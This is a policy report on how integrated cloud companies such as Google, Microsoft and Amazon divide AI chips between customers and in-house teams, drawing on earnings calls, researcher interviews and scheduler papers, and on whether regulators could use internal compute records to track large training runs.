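# How Integrated Cloud Companies Allocate Computing Power and Approve Large AI Training Runs, and Whether Regulators Could Use the Records

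## In-house training runs and the records they leave

Companies make large AI models by running one long calculation, called training, on thousands of specialised chips at once. A handful of firms own most of the world's supply of these chips, and several, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, both rent them out and train their own models on them. When an outside customer rents chips for training, the provider has to know whom to bill, so a government that wants to learn who is building the most powerful models can ask for the billing records. When the company trains its own model, there is no customer to bill, so the government would have to rely on whatever records the company keeps for its own purposes when it allocates chips and approves large training runs.

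### Chips, runs and the companies that have both

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the simple, parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, called TPUs, while Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. Engineers mount several accelerators in one computer and link many computers into a cluster so thousands of chips can work on the same model.

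A training run, the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one, is rarely a single event. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model from Microsoft's in-house laboratory, describes a main phase in which the model learned from 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text), further phases totalling 3.55 trillion, and then reinforcement learning, in which the team rewarded good answers. The team trained three specialist models this way and combined them into one. It also trained smaller models of several sizes to see which design choices still worked as size increased. Such work runs as many separate jobs, and long jobs crash and restart. Calculating the total computation for the finished model requires deciding which jobs belong to it and adding them up.

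An integrated cloud company, as the term is used here, rents out computing power at very large scale and also trains its own AI models on it. The definition is narrower than "hyperscalers", the usual word for the largest owners of data centers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Oracle fits the narrower definition poorly because it rents out chips but is not known for large models of its own. Meta also fits poorly because, although it trains models, it provides its computing mostly to itself, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what cloud providers could do for AI regulation.

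Google is the clearest case. It held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, mainly because of its TPUs. Epoch AI describes that capacity as split between the Google DeepMind laboratory, other uses inside Google, and cloud customers, so not all of it goes to Gemini, the company's main family of models.

In the first years of the AI boom, Microsoft was mostly OpenAI's host and investor. In June 2026 it announced seven models of its own. Suleyman (2026), the head of the laboratory, gave the goal as "long term self-sufficiency" in *Building a hill-climbing machine*.

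Amazon's position has changed more. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reported that the company was retreating from most of its in-house line in favour of a single larger effort. By December Amazon had released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) whose weights customers can modify. Amazon said it did the later stages of Ergo's training on a mix of chips that included Trainium, according to Herrera's *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (2026). Amazon's importance in AI still comes mostly from hosting other companies, above all Anthropic.

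In China, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also rent out computing power and train models, but with far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together hold just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American owners.

Companies own far more chips than they train on. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An outsider who knows how many chips a company has bought therefore still knows little about how many its own researchers got.

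### One run, rented and in-house

If a start-up wants 10,000 accelerators for two months, the provider first checks who the start-up is. Where a know-your-customer rule applies, the provider must do this by law and sometimes must also check what the chips are for. The two firms sign a contract that specifies the machines and the price. The provider then meters the start-up's usage and sends an invoice.

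Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers, and interviewed providers, to find out what records they keep. Providers already hold the customer's name, billing address, payment details and IP addresses, along with the hardware the customer requested and the hours used. They track power draw and the traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and some record how busy each chip is. By design, they typically cannot inspect the customer's code or training data. Heim and colleagues judged that a customer can fake much of the identity information but will find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing figures.

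Such a customer record is useful to a regulator partly because two companies have their own reasons to want it accurate. The start-up would object to an invoice for chips it never used, and the provider would object to unpaid usage.

If the provider's own research laboratory wants the same 10,000 chips for the same two months, someone senior has to decide that the project is worth the money, including the rent the chips would otherwise earn. The laboratory receives a quota, an amount of capacity it may use, usually at a stated priority and for a stated period. An engineer submits the job to the scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run on which machines and when. The scheduler produces a job log, which records who submitted the job, which machines it ran on, when it started and stopped, and how it ended. Afterwards, the finance department may bill the laboratory for the capacity,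 a practice called chargeback, at a price the company sets for itself, or it may leave the cost in a shared budget.

Microsoft's run illustrates how detailed these logs can be. The team ran the main phase on about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, in one cluster at a data center that Microsoft operates itself. Microsoft AI says its operators could look up a job's queue, its priority, whether the scheduler had admitted it, which machines it was on, how often it had restarted, its training configuration and how many steps it had completed. The company stored logs and measurements in a database meant for long retention. The records were meant to help engineers tell whether a stalled job was waiting its turn or a machine had broken.

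An internal compute record is any record of a company's own use of its chips, from the quota grant to the internal charge. It can contain more technical detail than a customer record, since a company is free to inspect its own code and settings. But it is weaker evidence, because no contract states the run's purpose, no second firm has checked the hours, and the job is likely to be under the name of an engineer or team rather than a legal entity. Staff keep the logs to repair machines, and they can stop recording a field once it no longer helps with that.

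A cloud provider can host both its customers' training runs and its own. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, with Anthropic's coming mainly from Google and Amazon. If Anthropic trains a model on Google's TPUs, Google has an invoice as a record, but if Google DeepMind trains one of the same size on the same kind of chip, Google may have only a quota entry and some logs.

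### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

"Approving a large run" can mean several things inside a company, and evidence about one of them often gets taken for evidence about another.

The most expensive decision is how much capacity to build. Herrera reports that Amazon forecast $220 billion in capital spending for 2026. Companies disclose such figures because investors ask about them, but the figures give no information about any particular model.

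Companies next divide their existing computing power between cloud customers and in-house teams, and then among the teams. This produces a set of quotas, which may not match what the teams use. At Microsoft AI, each queue of jobs has preferred racks of machines. Other queues can borrow those racks when they are idle, and the original queue can take them back. A regulator who saw only the quota table would not know about this borrowing.

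The scheduler admits a training run if the team's quota covers it and enough suitable machines are free. In Microsoft's system, machines must also pass a series of hardware tests before they can run any job. These checks concern only queues and equipment, so they would not distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. A manager or committee may also have judged whether the run should happen, but a record that the scheduler admitted it does not prove that anyone reviewed it.

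Last, the company decides whether to release the finished model. Microsoft AI sets safety thresholds at this point, and a model that falls below any of them cannot go forward. By then the company has already used the computing power, and even if it doesn't release the model, its staff can use it and a thief can steal it. A company can therefore have strict release rules and still have very loose control over what it trains.

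### Counting a run in FLOP

Laws and policy proposals measure the size of a training run in FLOP, floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, typically a multiplication or an addition. The total follows from four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it never waited for data. Utilization is the share of that speed that the job achieves. Take an invented run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilization for 30 days. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so:

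100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

Utilization is the uncertain number in this calculation. The assumed 40% is reasonable, since Amazon says the industry considers 40% to 50% well optimized, according to Pulse 2.0's *Amazon Trainium Gains Traction Among World Model AI Startups*. Amazon also says one start-up reached 80% on Amazon's newest Trainium chip, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. At 80%, the hypothetical cluster would reach the same total in 15 days. Anyone calculating the total also needs to know whether the job used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, because many accelerators have a peak speed about twice as high with 8-bit numbers.

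An invoice or a basic job log shows how many chips were used and for how long. For the invented run, that is 72 million chip-hours, from which an outsider can calculate only an upper limit of about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming full utilization. Heim and colleagues call this product of computing power and time a "compute budget". The holder can use it to train one big model or ten models a tenth the size, or to answer users' questions with an existing model. Their paper uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a customer has consumed. Extending this to a whole company means showing that all its declared workloads add up to the capacity of its chips. Without that step, even a complete and accurate record of one run does not show what the remaining chips were doing.

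The total can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and each token. Microsoft reported 34.7 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens for the base model of MAI-Thinking-1. That gives roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifteenth of the invented run, excluding the reinforcement learning and the ladder of smaller models. When a company publishes neither figure, the total can only be estimated from the chips and hours used.

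Lawmakers like FLOP thresholds for several reasons. Heim and colleagues argue that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models that take a great deal of computing to train. Inspectors can count chips. A company also knows roughly how many chips and days it has set aside before a run begins, when there is no model yet to test. And a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. The invented run comes out just above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that American rules have used more than once, and very few firms could pay for a run that size. The weakness is that FLOP measures a model's risks only indirectly. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can do what once took a model above it.

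### The question, and the evidence for an answer

Heim and colleagues, who want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, write that a company should not escape oversight by classing its usage as "internal provisions". Even if a rule covered such usage, internal compute records could do for a regulator what customer records do only under certain conditions. The records would have to exist and be kept long enough for someone to read them. They would have to connect separate jobs to one model, and preferably to a person who approved it. The law would have to entitle the regulator to see them, and the regulator would need some reason to believe them, since the company under scrutiny would have produced them itself.

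Public evidence on all this is partial. Even chip ownership, the easiest part to observe from outside, has to be estimated. Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, divides that revenue among them using analysts' figures, and adjusts the result based on the companies' capital spending. How a company then shares its chips among its own teams is even harder to observe. Disclosure can be uneven within a single company. Microsoft's technical report describes its cluster in unusual detail, but in Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* the entry for training time reads "The provider has not supplied this information."

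Executives and employees sometimes talk about who gets the chips, and internal documents occasionally become public, usually during a dispute. Engineering papers are more exact, but they describe machines and seldom mention who gave permission. Company accounts are audited but combine thousands of projects into one figure. Published safety policies set out what a company intends, and incident reports show some of what it did when something went wrong. Statutes define what a regulator may demand, and policy papers debate what it should be able to demand. A small technical literature tests whether anyone could detect a false record.

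## What executives, employees and internal documents say about who gets the chips

Throughout 2026, Microsoft and Google told investors that customers wanted more AI computing power than the companies could supply. During a shortage, a company could rent out any chip it gives to its in-house laboratory, so investors began asking executives how they divide chips between cloud customers and their own researchers. The executives' answers make up much of the public evidence on this question. Researchers who have worked at Google describe the process less favorably, and internal Amazon documents set out one division's rules for allocating GPUs.

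### Microsoft: applications, then research, then Azure

Microsoft's shares fell after it reported results on 28 January 2026, although earnings had grown 24%. On the call with investors, a Morgan Stanley analyst attributed the fall to worries that capital spending was growing faster than expected and that Azure, the company's cloud business, was growing perhaps a little slower. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, replied with an unusually direct account of where new chips go (Microsoft, 2026, call transcript).

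Hood said Microsoft's own applications get capacity first because use of its assistants for office work (M365 Copilot) and programming (GitHub Copilot) is growing quickly. Research and development comes next, including GPUs for the AI researchers the company has hired in recent years, and Azure gets the remainder. Hood suggested that investors treat the company's Azure forecast as a guide to how much capacity it had allocated there.

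In this order, serving Copilot users comes before training new models. Training falls under research and development, and the roughly 8,000 GPUs used to train MAI-Thinking-1 presumably came from that share. But Hood didn't say how large the share is, and her answer wouldn't help an investor identify a particular training run.

She did give one figure, saying that Azure would have grown "over 40" percent, rather than the reported 39%, if it had received all the GPUs that came online between July and December 2025. Sending some of them elsewhere therefore lowered Azure's growth by at least about one percentage point, though "over 40" sets no upper limit. Revenue is also a poor measure of how many chips went elsewhere, since a GPU switched on in mid-December would have earned very little by the end of that month. The comparison also doesn't separate the GPUs used for Copilot from those given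 to researchers. An outsider can conclude little more than that Microsoft kept back enough chips to affect Azure's results.

Azure's growth has since passed the level Hood named. Martin (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* that Azure grew 48% in the quarter that ended in September 2026, after 43% the quarter before. Microsoft could have achieved this by giving Azure a larger share of its chips or by installing more chips without changing the shares, and the growth rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

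Hood's other remarks on the same call also suggest that her order was not a strict ranking. Earlier, in her prepared remarks, she had listed Azure customers, the Copilots, research teams and the replacement of worn-out equipment as competing claims on new supply, without ranking them. A few minutes after describing the order, she told another analyst that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful lives. For some of the largest customers, the contracts cover the whole life of the chip. OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in contracted business that Microsoft had not yet counted as revenue.

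A chip that Microsoft has sold for the chip's entire life can't also be left over after the researchers take their share. The order of priority most plausibly applies only to capacity nobody has reserved, though Hood didn't say this. If so, Azure comes last only when Microsoft allocates uncommitted chips, and "the remainder" may still be a very large part of the whole.

The split can also change within a quarter. Hood credited part of Azure's growth to efficiency gains that let Microsoft move some capacity to Azure and sell it before the quarter ended, so information about the split from October would have been out of date by December.

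Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended the policy on the same call. He said Microsoft did not want to maximize just one of its businesses and valued customers for its Copilots as well as for Azure. He also argued that investors should think of computing power as a form of research spending. He had been blunter three months earlier, on the October 2025 call. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, he said Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because these would set it apart in the long run, and that he felt better each time the company turned some business away. So at least some of the computing power Microsoft uses in-house is capacity it refused to sell to customers.

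On the January call, Nadella also said that Microsoft would deploy Maia 200, its newest accelerator, starting with its superintelligence team, which Suleyman heads. The team would use the chips to run models and generate synthetic training data, and Microsoft would also use them to run models for Copilot and cloud customers. Nadella didn't say how many chips the team would get. Microsoft did disclose that it had added nearly one gigawatt of data-center capacity in total that quarter. When a UBS analyst asked about future additions "regardless of how you allocate" them, Hood spoke about building everywhere as fast as possible but gave no figures.

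### Google: the frontier first, but half for Cloud

Google's executives have said more than Microsoft's, and on more occasions, which lets readers check their statements against each other. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google and its parent Alphabet, described the basic procedure in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of a call on 4 February. The company gathers estimates of what its divisions and customers will need and what each investment might earn. It uses these to set its total spending, which at the time of the call was $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. It then divides the money across the organization and keeps checking through the year whether conditions have changed.

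A month later she gave more detail at an investor conference (Alphabet, 2026, preliminary transcript). She said her team asks what return to expect before it commits computing power to Search, Cloud or the self-driving company Waymo. It then tracks the results "on a very frequent basis" and may move capacity if one area turns out to need more than another. Google's own teams mostly use TPUs, which makes this easier because the company can shift the same machines from one internal use to another.

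Ashkenazi also said that "approximately half or just over half" of Google's computing power for machine learning would go to Cloud in 2026.

She gave the figure in early March as a plan for the whole year. She didn't say whether she was counting chips, calculations or money, or whether she meant all of Google's accelerators or just the new ones. "Cloud" also covers more than chips rented to other AI developers. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in July that the chips serving cloud customers mostly run Google's own models for them. When a bank sends questions to Gemini through Google Cloud, the work counts as Cloud even though Google trained, owns and runs the model. So Google probably provides well below half of its computing power to outsiders for training.

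If Cloud gets half or slightly more, half or slightly less is left for Google DeepMind, Search, YouTube, Waymo and everything else. Ashkenazi didn't break down that remainder, so Google DeepMind's part could be most of it or a modest fraction.

In an interview on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison, Pichai described his own role in allocating computing power. Collison asked whether, now that chips cost so much, projects get separate budgets for staff and TPUs or a single budget for both. Pichai answered that Google had always had a compute budget, even before AI, and that the shortage had become acute. He said he now sets aside an hour every week to review compute allocation "at a pretty granular level", and that he knows how many units of computing power each project and team is using, "or at least I have that information".

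This may be the most important statement any executive has made on the subject for a regulator. It means that Google already measures its internal use by team and by project, and that its top executives see the measurements. Google would therefore find it hard to argue that such figures are impossible to produce.

However, a project is a much larger unit than a training run. "Gemini" covers the main runs, thousands of experiments that lead up to them, and possibly the work of running test versions, so a total for Gemini would not reveal how much computing went into any one model. The weekly figures may also be a summary that staff assemble for the meeting, not the output of a single database. Elsewhere in the interview, Pichai spoke about getting the data "connected and flowing through" so that AI could help him allocate capital and chips. He seemed to be describing information that the company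 has but keeps in several places.

Collison's co-host, Elad Gil, asked how Google weighs cloud customers' needs against its own. Pichai said that the cloud team plans its needs ahead, as the internal teams do, and signs long-term commitments with customers based on that plan. He said those commitments are then "sacrosanct". He added that the cloud team would probably say it doesn't get the computing power it wants either.

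Pichai has given investors a different order of priorities. On 29 April, in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked what criteria he used to choose between internal and external projects. Pichai said allocation starts with what Google DeepMind needs to train frontier models, since everything else depends on those models. Long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud come next. He conceded, without giving a figure, that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. Hood made the same admission about Azure and did give a number.

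Pichai repeated the ranking three months later, on Alphabet's earnings call of 22 July. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) contains his prepared remarks, but he discussed allocation mainly in his replies to analysts. Those replies are in *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call* (AllMind, 2026), a third-party transcript with some obvious mishearings, so the quoted wording may not be exact. When an analyst asked how he balanced outside demand for TPUs against Google's own, Pichai said the first priority was whatever the company needs to compete at the frontier in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. When a second analyst asked, he gave the same first priority and then named "core product areas like Search, YouTube, et cetera, as well as Cloud".

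Futurum's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* (2026), an analyst firm's commentary, turned this into three steps, with Search and YouTube ahead of Cloud. The transcript doesn't support putting Cloud last, because "as well as" could put it level with the other two. Google also seems unlikely to make all its cloud contracts wait for YouTube. The first step is firm, since Pichai stated it in April and twice in July, but the order of the rest is uncertain.

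He was clearer about priorities within Cloud. According to AllMind, Google favours customers who want its models and its finished products, such as data analytics and security tools. For customers who want raw computing power, Google increasingly looks for ways to put TPUs in their own data centers or in other companies' buildings. If this practice grows, some customers will train models on Google's chips but outside its cloud, and Google may not have the usage records that a rental would have produced.

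A company that promises to put frontier research first and always honor customers' contracts can't keep both promises if it has too few chips. Google's solution in July was to rent computing capacity from other companies. Ashkenazi said Google would do more of this in the third quarter, until its own data centers were ready, and that the cost would reduce Cloud's profit margin. Pichai said that some very large customers needed support right away, and that an expensive six-month deal was worth it if it secured several profitable years afterwards. One analyst on the call mentioned a deal with SpaceX.

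When Google rents computing power from another firm, that firm holds a contract and invoices in Google's name. Pichai presented the rented capacity as a way to serve cloud clients. If Google uses it that way, its in-house training runs stay on its own chips and don't appear in the other firm's records. The rental may still have made those runs possible, because moving customers' work to rented machines leaves more of Google's own chips for research.

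Pichai also announced on the July call that Google had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet, the main phase of training for Gemini 4. This is at least one case of a company publicly disclosing a very large run while it was still going on. He said Google was applying "a lot of our compute" to the effort but didn't give the number of chips, the location or the expected length. He was under no apparent obligation to mention the run.

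Coming second does not seem to have hurt Google's cloud business much. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reported that its revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the quarter after that call. Google DeepMind's priority evidently means that the plan starts with its needs, not that it gets the most chips or everything it asks for.

### What researchers at Google describe

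Current and former Google employees gave a quite different account in interviews that Bloomberg published in May 2026, which appear in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*. They said that computing power had become scarce and was available mostly to people on high-priority projects such as Gemini. Some felt that they were losing out to paying customers. Others said that access to chips affected which projects they chose and which leaders they attached themselves to.

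Until 2023, Google had two main AI laboratories. DeepMind, in London, was run from the top down, while researchers at Google Brain followed their own interests with little supervision. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie, who both later left Google, described how Brain shared out its chips. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. A researcher with a larger idea could pool credits with colleagues. Goldie said people also used the credits of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

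The credit market had clear advantages as a way of allocating chips. Nobody had to persuade a manager that an idea was good, and researchers who could wait for a quiet period got more computing for the same credits. The market would also have left a record of who spent what, and at what price, but the borrowing that Goldie describes would have made that record misleading. If five people lent their credits to a sixth, an outsider looking at the spending might see six modest users instead of one large experiment, because the informal arrangement between them would have existed mainly in conversations.

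Google merged the two laboratories in 2023 to catch up with OpenAI. Dai said that individual researchers still have a pool of computing power, but that it shrinks when the company is training a large model. Researchers who want more than their share tend to pick short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find those easier to justify.

He said that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. He seems to be the only named witness to this, and the article doesn't identify the model or the number of chips. Still, his account fits a company that puts frontier training first and honours its contracts with customers. When a big run needs more chips than planned, experimental research is the easiest thing to interrupt, because nobody outside the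 company is waiting for it and no contract requires it.

If Dai is right, Google can take back computing power it has granted internally. He contrasted this with the start-up he founded, where capacity he has paid for is his for the year.

Goldie complained about needing permission. As a founder, she said, she no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me" and can decide with her co-founder. The number shouldn't be taken literally, but it suggests that large requests go far up the hierarchy. She didn't say whether each layer leaves a written record. Google also offered her more computing power to try to keep her from leaving. If she had accepted, Google would have allocated it partly to retain her, and a usage record would be unlikely to show that.

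In the summer of 2025, Dai showed Gemini photographs of a board game and asked who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell him. He wanted to work on the problem, but after talking with colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough chips, and he left to found a company. By his account, no one formally refused him. A regulator who studied Google's approvals and rejections would learn nothing about projects like this, because people who expect to be turned down often don't ask. This matters less for oversight of large runs, which need a large allocation of chips at some point, but it would make records of requests a poor guide to what researchers would do if chips became plentiful.

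Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that researchers who join the big training run get chips, promotion and some of the glory, while those who don't may get no chips at all. Ioannis Antonoglou had plenty of computing power when he worked on the Go-playing system AlphaGo. He later worked on Gemini, the company's top priority, and thought Google was giving too little computing power to the later stages of its training, after the model has learned from its main body of text.

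All four now work at start-ups they helped to found. They compete with Google for staff and money, partly by offering freedom from a large company's bureaucracy. Goldie said she had found about as much computing power outside Google as it had promised her, a claim that could help her new company. McGrath left in the year of the merger and can't have seen much of what followed. But the article also draws on unnamed people who were still at Google, and the details about the credit market come from two former staff members. The article quotes Google as replying that a "rigorous, ongoing process" directs computing power to the most important priorities. The quoted reply doesn't address the 2024 pause.

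### Amazon's retail division, and the gap in China

The best evidence on Amazon is a set of internal documents that Business Insider reported on in 2025. They concern the retail division, which gets its GPUs from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. By 2024 the division was short of GPUs, at one point by more than 1,000 P5 instances. A P5 instance was then a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, so the shortfall exceeded 8,000 GPUs. Microsoft used about as many GPUs, of a newer type, for the main phase of MAI-Thinking-1.

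The division responded with Project Greenland, which put GPUs into a central pool and required teams to make a case for a share. Managers ranked the proposals partly by expected financial return, and they could take GPUs back from a team if another project needed them more.

Greenland is the closest thing in this evidence to a set of allocation rules. Hood and Pichai described principles, while the Amazon documents set out criteria for choosing between individual projects. The system for recalling GPUs also requires someone to know which team has them. The documents are useful, too, because Amazon's staff wrote them for each other, not to reassure investors or promote a start-up.

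These documents are of limited use because they cover Amazon's retail division, which uses AI for things like recommending products and running warehouses. A separate group develops Amazon's large language models, and the documents don't explain how that group gets its chips or who approves its training runs. It may have had its own reserved supply throughout the shortage. The shortage also began before Amazon had large numbers of its newer Trainium chips. The documents do show that the retail division ran short of GPUs while Amazon rented them to outside customers, and that the division responded by writing down who would get what.

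There is too little evidence about Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to give a similar account of them. They may differ considerably from the American companies in how they choose between renting chips out and keeping them, because they have far fewer chips and American export controls restrict which ones they can buy.

### Who gives way, and what managers can see

The sharpest disagreement is between Pichai, who says that Google DeepMind's needs come first, and researchers at the same laboratory who say they can't get chips. Both could be right, because Pichai explains those needs in terms of training frontier models, while Dai, Goldie and the others were mostly talking about the laboratory's other work. Google DeepMind as a whole could therefore have first claim on chips even if an individual researcher there has low priority.

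The researchers' impression that customers get chips before they do also fits with Pichai's account. He ranks frontier training above Cloud when he plans, but once Google has signed a contract, the customer's share is fixed, while the researchers' share can still change. Who loses chips when plans go wrong is more revealing than who comes first in the plan. The best evidence on that is Dai's account of 2024, when other research projects lost chips.

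Microsoft and Google seem to differ over what comes first. Hood puts the Copilots ahead of research, while Pichai starts with research. This could reflect their businesses, since Microsoft could rely on OpenAI's models while it built up its own laboratory, and Google has long relied on Gemini. It could also reflect what each executive had to explain that day. Hood was answering a complaint that Azure had grown too slowly, so it helped to point to paying Copilot users. On the July call, Pichai faced questions about whether Gemini could keep up with its rivals. American securities law gives executives good reason not to tell investors anything false but leaves them plenty of room to choose what to emphasize, and neither company has published figures that would settle the matter.

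The witnesses agree on other points, and their agreement is stronger evidence because their interests differ. Executives and researchers both describe a shortage. At Google and in Amazon's retail division, people well above individual teams decide who gets scarce chips and can reassign them later. Pichai can see use by project and team, and Ashkenazi's staff track the returns on each area's share. The managers of Project Greenland needed to know which team held which GPUs. So it is reasonable to believe that Google and at least part of Amazon already collect the figures a regulator would want first. Hood's comparison for Azure implies that Microsoft's finance staff can also trace where new GPUs went, at least by line of business.

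None of these people describes the approval of a particular training run. When they explain how they choose, they talk about expected returns, demand from users, promises to customers and the need to keep up with competitors. They don't mention a run's size in FLOP or what the finished model might be able to do. Companies may well consider these things elsewhere, but Pichai says the hour he spends on computing power each week is about getting the most value from it.

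Usage figures by team could still help an inspector find an undeclared run. A very large run would appear as a jump in one team's use, though a burst of smaller experiments could produce the same jump. During a shortage, a run big enough to push other projects aside for a quarter, as Dai says happened in 2024, would also reduce other teams' use at the same time. To hide the run, a company would have to alter the other teams' figures too, and explain to the researchers who lost their chips why the figures don't match what they remember.

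## What engineering papers show about quotas, schedulers and job logs

Engineers at Google, Microsoft and Meta have published detailed descriptions of the kind of software that could supply Pichai's weekly figures on computing use by team and project. They wrote for other engineers rather than regulators, mostly to explain how to waste fewer machines.

Most of the full descriptions are now several years old. The best account of Google's scheduler is from 2015, Microsoft's are from 2019 and 2022, and Meta's is from 2024. Meta isn't an integrated cloud company, but it has documented the process unusually well. Papers from 2025 and 2026 add figures on efficiency and on very large runs but don't describe the whole process again.

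### How a team gets its quota

Google runs its applications on a scheduler called Borg. Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, define quota as amounts of processing, memory, disk and other resources at a given priority for a period of time, typically months. For example, a user might have a quota of 20 tebibytes of memory at production priority in a particular cell until the end of July. A cell is a group of machines that Google manages as one unit, and the median cell has about 10,000 machines. Quota caps the total resources a user's jobs can request at any one time, but the user can divide that capacity among jobs in any way.

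Quota at a higher priority costs more. Google limits production-priority quota to what a cell physically has, so a team that buys it can expect its jobs to run. Verma and colleagues say that many teams buy more than they need to protect themselves against a future shortage. Google responds by overselling quota at lower priorities, and it gives every user unlimited quota at priority zero, though a job at that level may wait a long time for a machine. The quotas in such a system add up to far more than the machines that exist, so compute accounting could not start from the quota table.

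Verma and colleagues say that Google allocates quota outside Borg, as part of planning how many machines to buy. Google had earlier tried allocating it by auction. Stokely, Winget and colleagues describe six experimental auctions over several months in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009, posted 2025).

Google gave each engineering team "budget dollars". On an internal web page, a team entered the bundle of processors, memory and disk it wanted, any alternatives it would accept equally well, and the most it would pay. It could also offer resources for sale. The company set a starting price for each resource:

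starting price = cost × a weight that rises with how busy the resource is

Software then ran the auction as a simulation. It added up what bidders wanted at the current prices, raised the price of any resource for which demand exceeded supply, and repeated this until there were none. All winners paid the same price per unit. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes.

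Some teams moved to less crowded clusters, as Google had hoped. Others paid a large premium to stay where they were, because moving would have meant re-engineering their software. Teams also got better at guessing prices. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's bid and the price it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.09%. Teams also became better at trading for profit, and Google redesigned its internal budgeting in response, to discourage hoarding. A team's purchases are weak evidence of what it runs if it may buy capacity to sell later.

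The auctions did not include accelerators, and the paper does not report how long they continued. But they show that an internal market in computing, like the one for chips that former Google Brain researchers remember, can leave precise records of who wanted what, where and at what price, though the bids did not state what the computing was for.

Meta relies on plans and promises instead, according to an engineering post on its capacity planning for AI training. A product group such as Threads, the company's text-based social network, enters which accelerators it wants, how many, and for how long. The forecasts cover five years, quarter by quarter. A central team checks the requests against the budget and the available power and floor space. Senior leaders then review the plan and its expected returns and approve it. The approved plan becomes a "capacity contract", an internal commitment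 to supply a set amount of computing capacity for a set period.

Meta's planning data includes the largest number of accelerators that Meta can allocate together for a single job, and this field would interest a regulator more than the others. A group that needed a very high value would presumably be planning a very large run, and the data would include this before the run began, although only as a forecast about hardware.

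Under fixed quotas, some teams queue while other teams' chips sit idle. *DeepShare* (2026) reports on a university cluster with 219 GPUs divided among 12 groups by monthly quota. Over one week, average GPU compute utilization was 19.8%. Users submitted bursts of jobs during the day, filled their groups' quotas, and left the chips idle until the next burst. The cluster is far smaller than Google's, but the problem helps explain why the large companies let teams borrow each other's capacity, and why teams' actual use differs from their quotas.

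### From submission to running machines

An engineer starts a job by submitting a description of it. On Philly, the older of the two Microsoft systems, users stated how many GPUs they needed and supplied a package with their training code (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*). At Meta, the engineer must also choose which budget to bill for the run.

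The scheduler then checks the quota. Borg rejects a job immediately if its owner has too little quota at the requested priority. Meta's scheduler, MAST, lets a team over its quota submit work, but that work runs at the lowest priority and must make way when something more important arrives (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *MAST*). Microsoft's later system, Singularity, treats quota as flexible, so a job may get more or fewer GPUs than it asked for. Microsoft charges users for what they use and lets others have the rest (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022, *Singularity*).

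Admitted jobs wait in a queue. MAST ranks them by priority and breaks ties with a score, which Choudhury and colleagues call credit:

credit = a × waiting time (up to a cap) + b × (1 − the team's recent use ÷ all teams' recent use)

The constants a and b are weights that Meta can adjust. A job therefore rises in the queue if it has waited a long time or if its team has used little computing power lately. MAST has seven priority levels, and only 3% of workloads ran at the highest. Staff assign each team's level by hand "based on business priorities". Human judgment is easiest to see at this step, where staff decide a team's standing rather than the merits of a run.

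Next the scheduler has to find machines. For training on many chips, it usually has to assemble the full set before the job starts, because each chip needs the others' results to continue. Philly waited two or three minutes to collect enough GPUs close together. If it failed, it released the ones it had and tried again two minutes later. After several failures, it accepted GPUs that were farther apart. MAST searches more widely, across every region that has the right data and hardware. A scheduler in each region works out where the job could go and scores the plan, and the job goes to the region with the best score.

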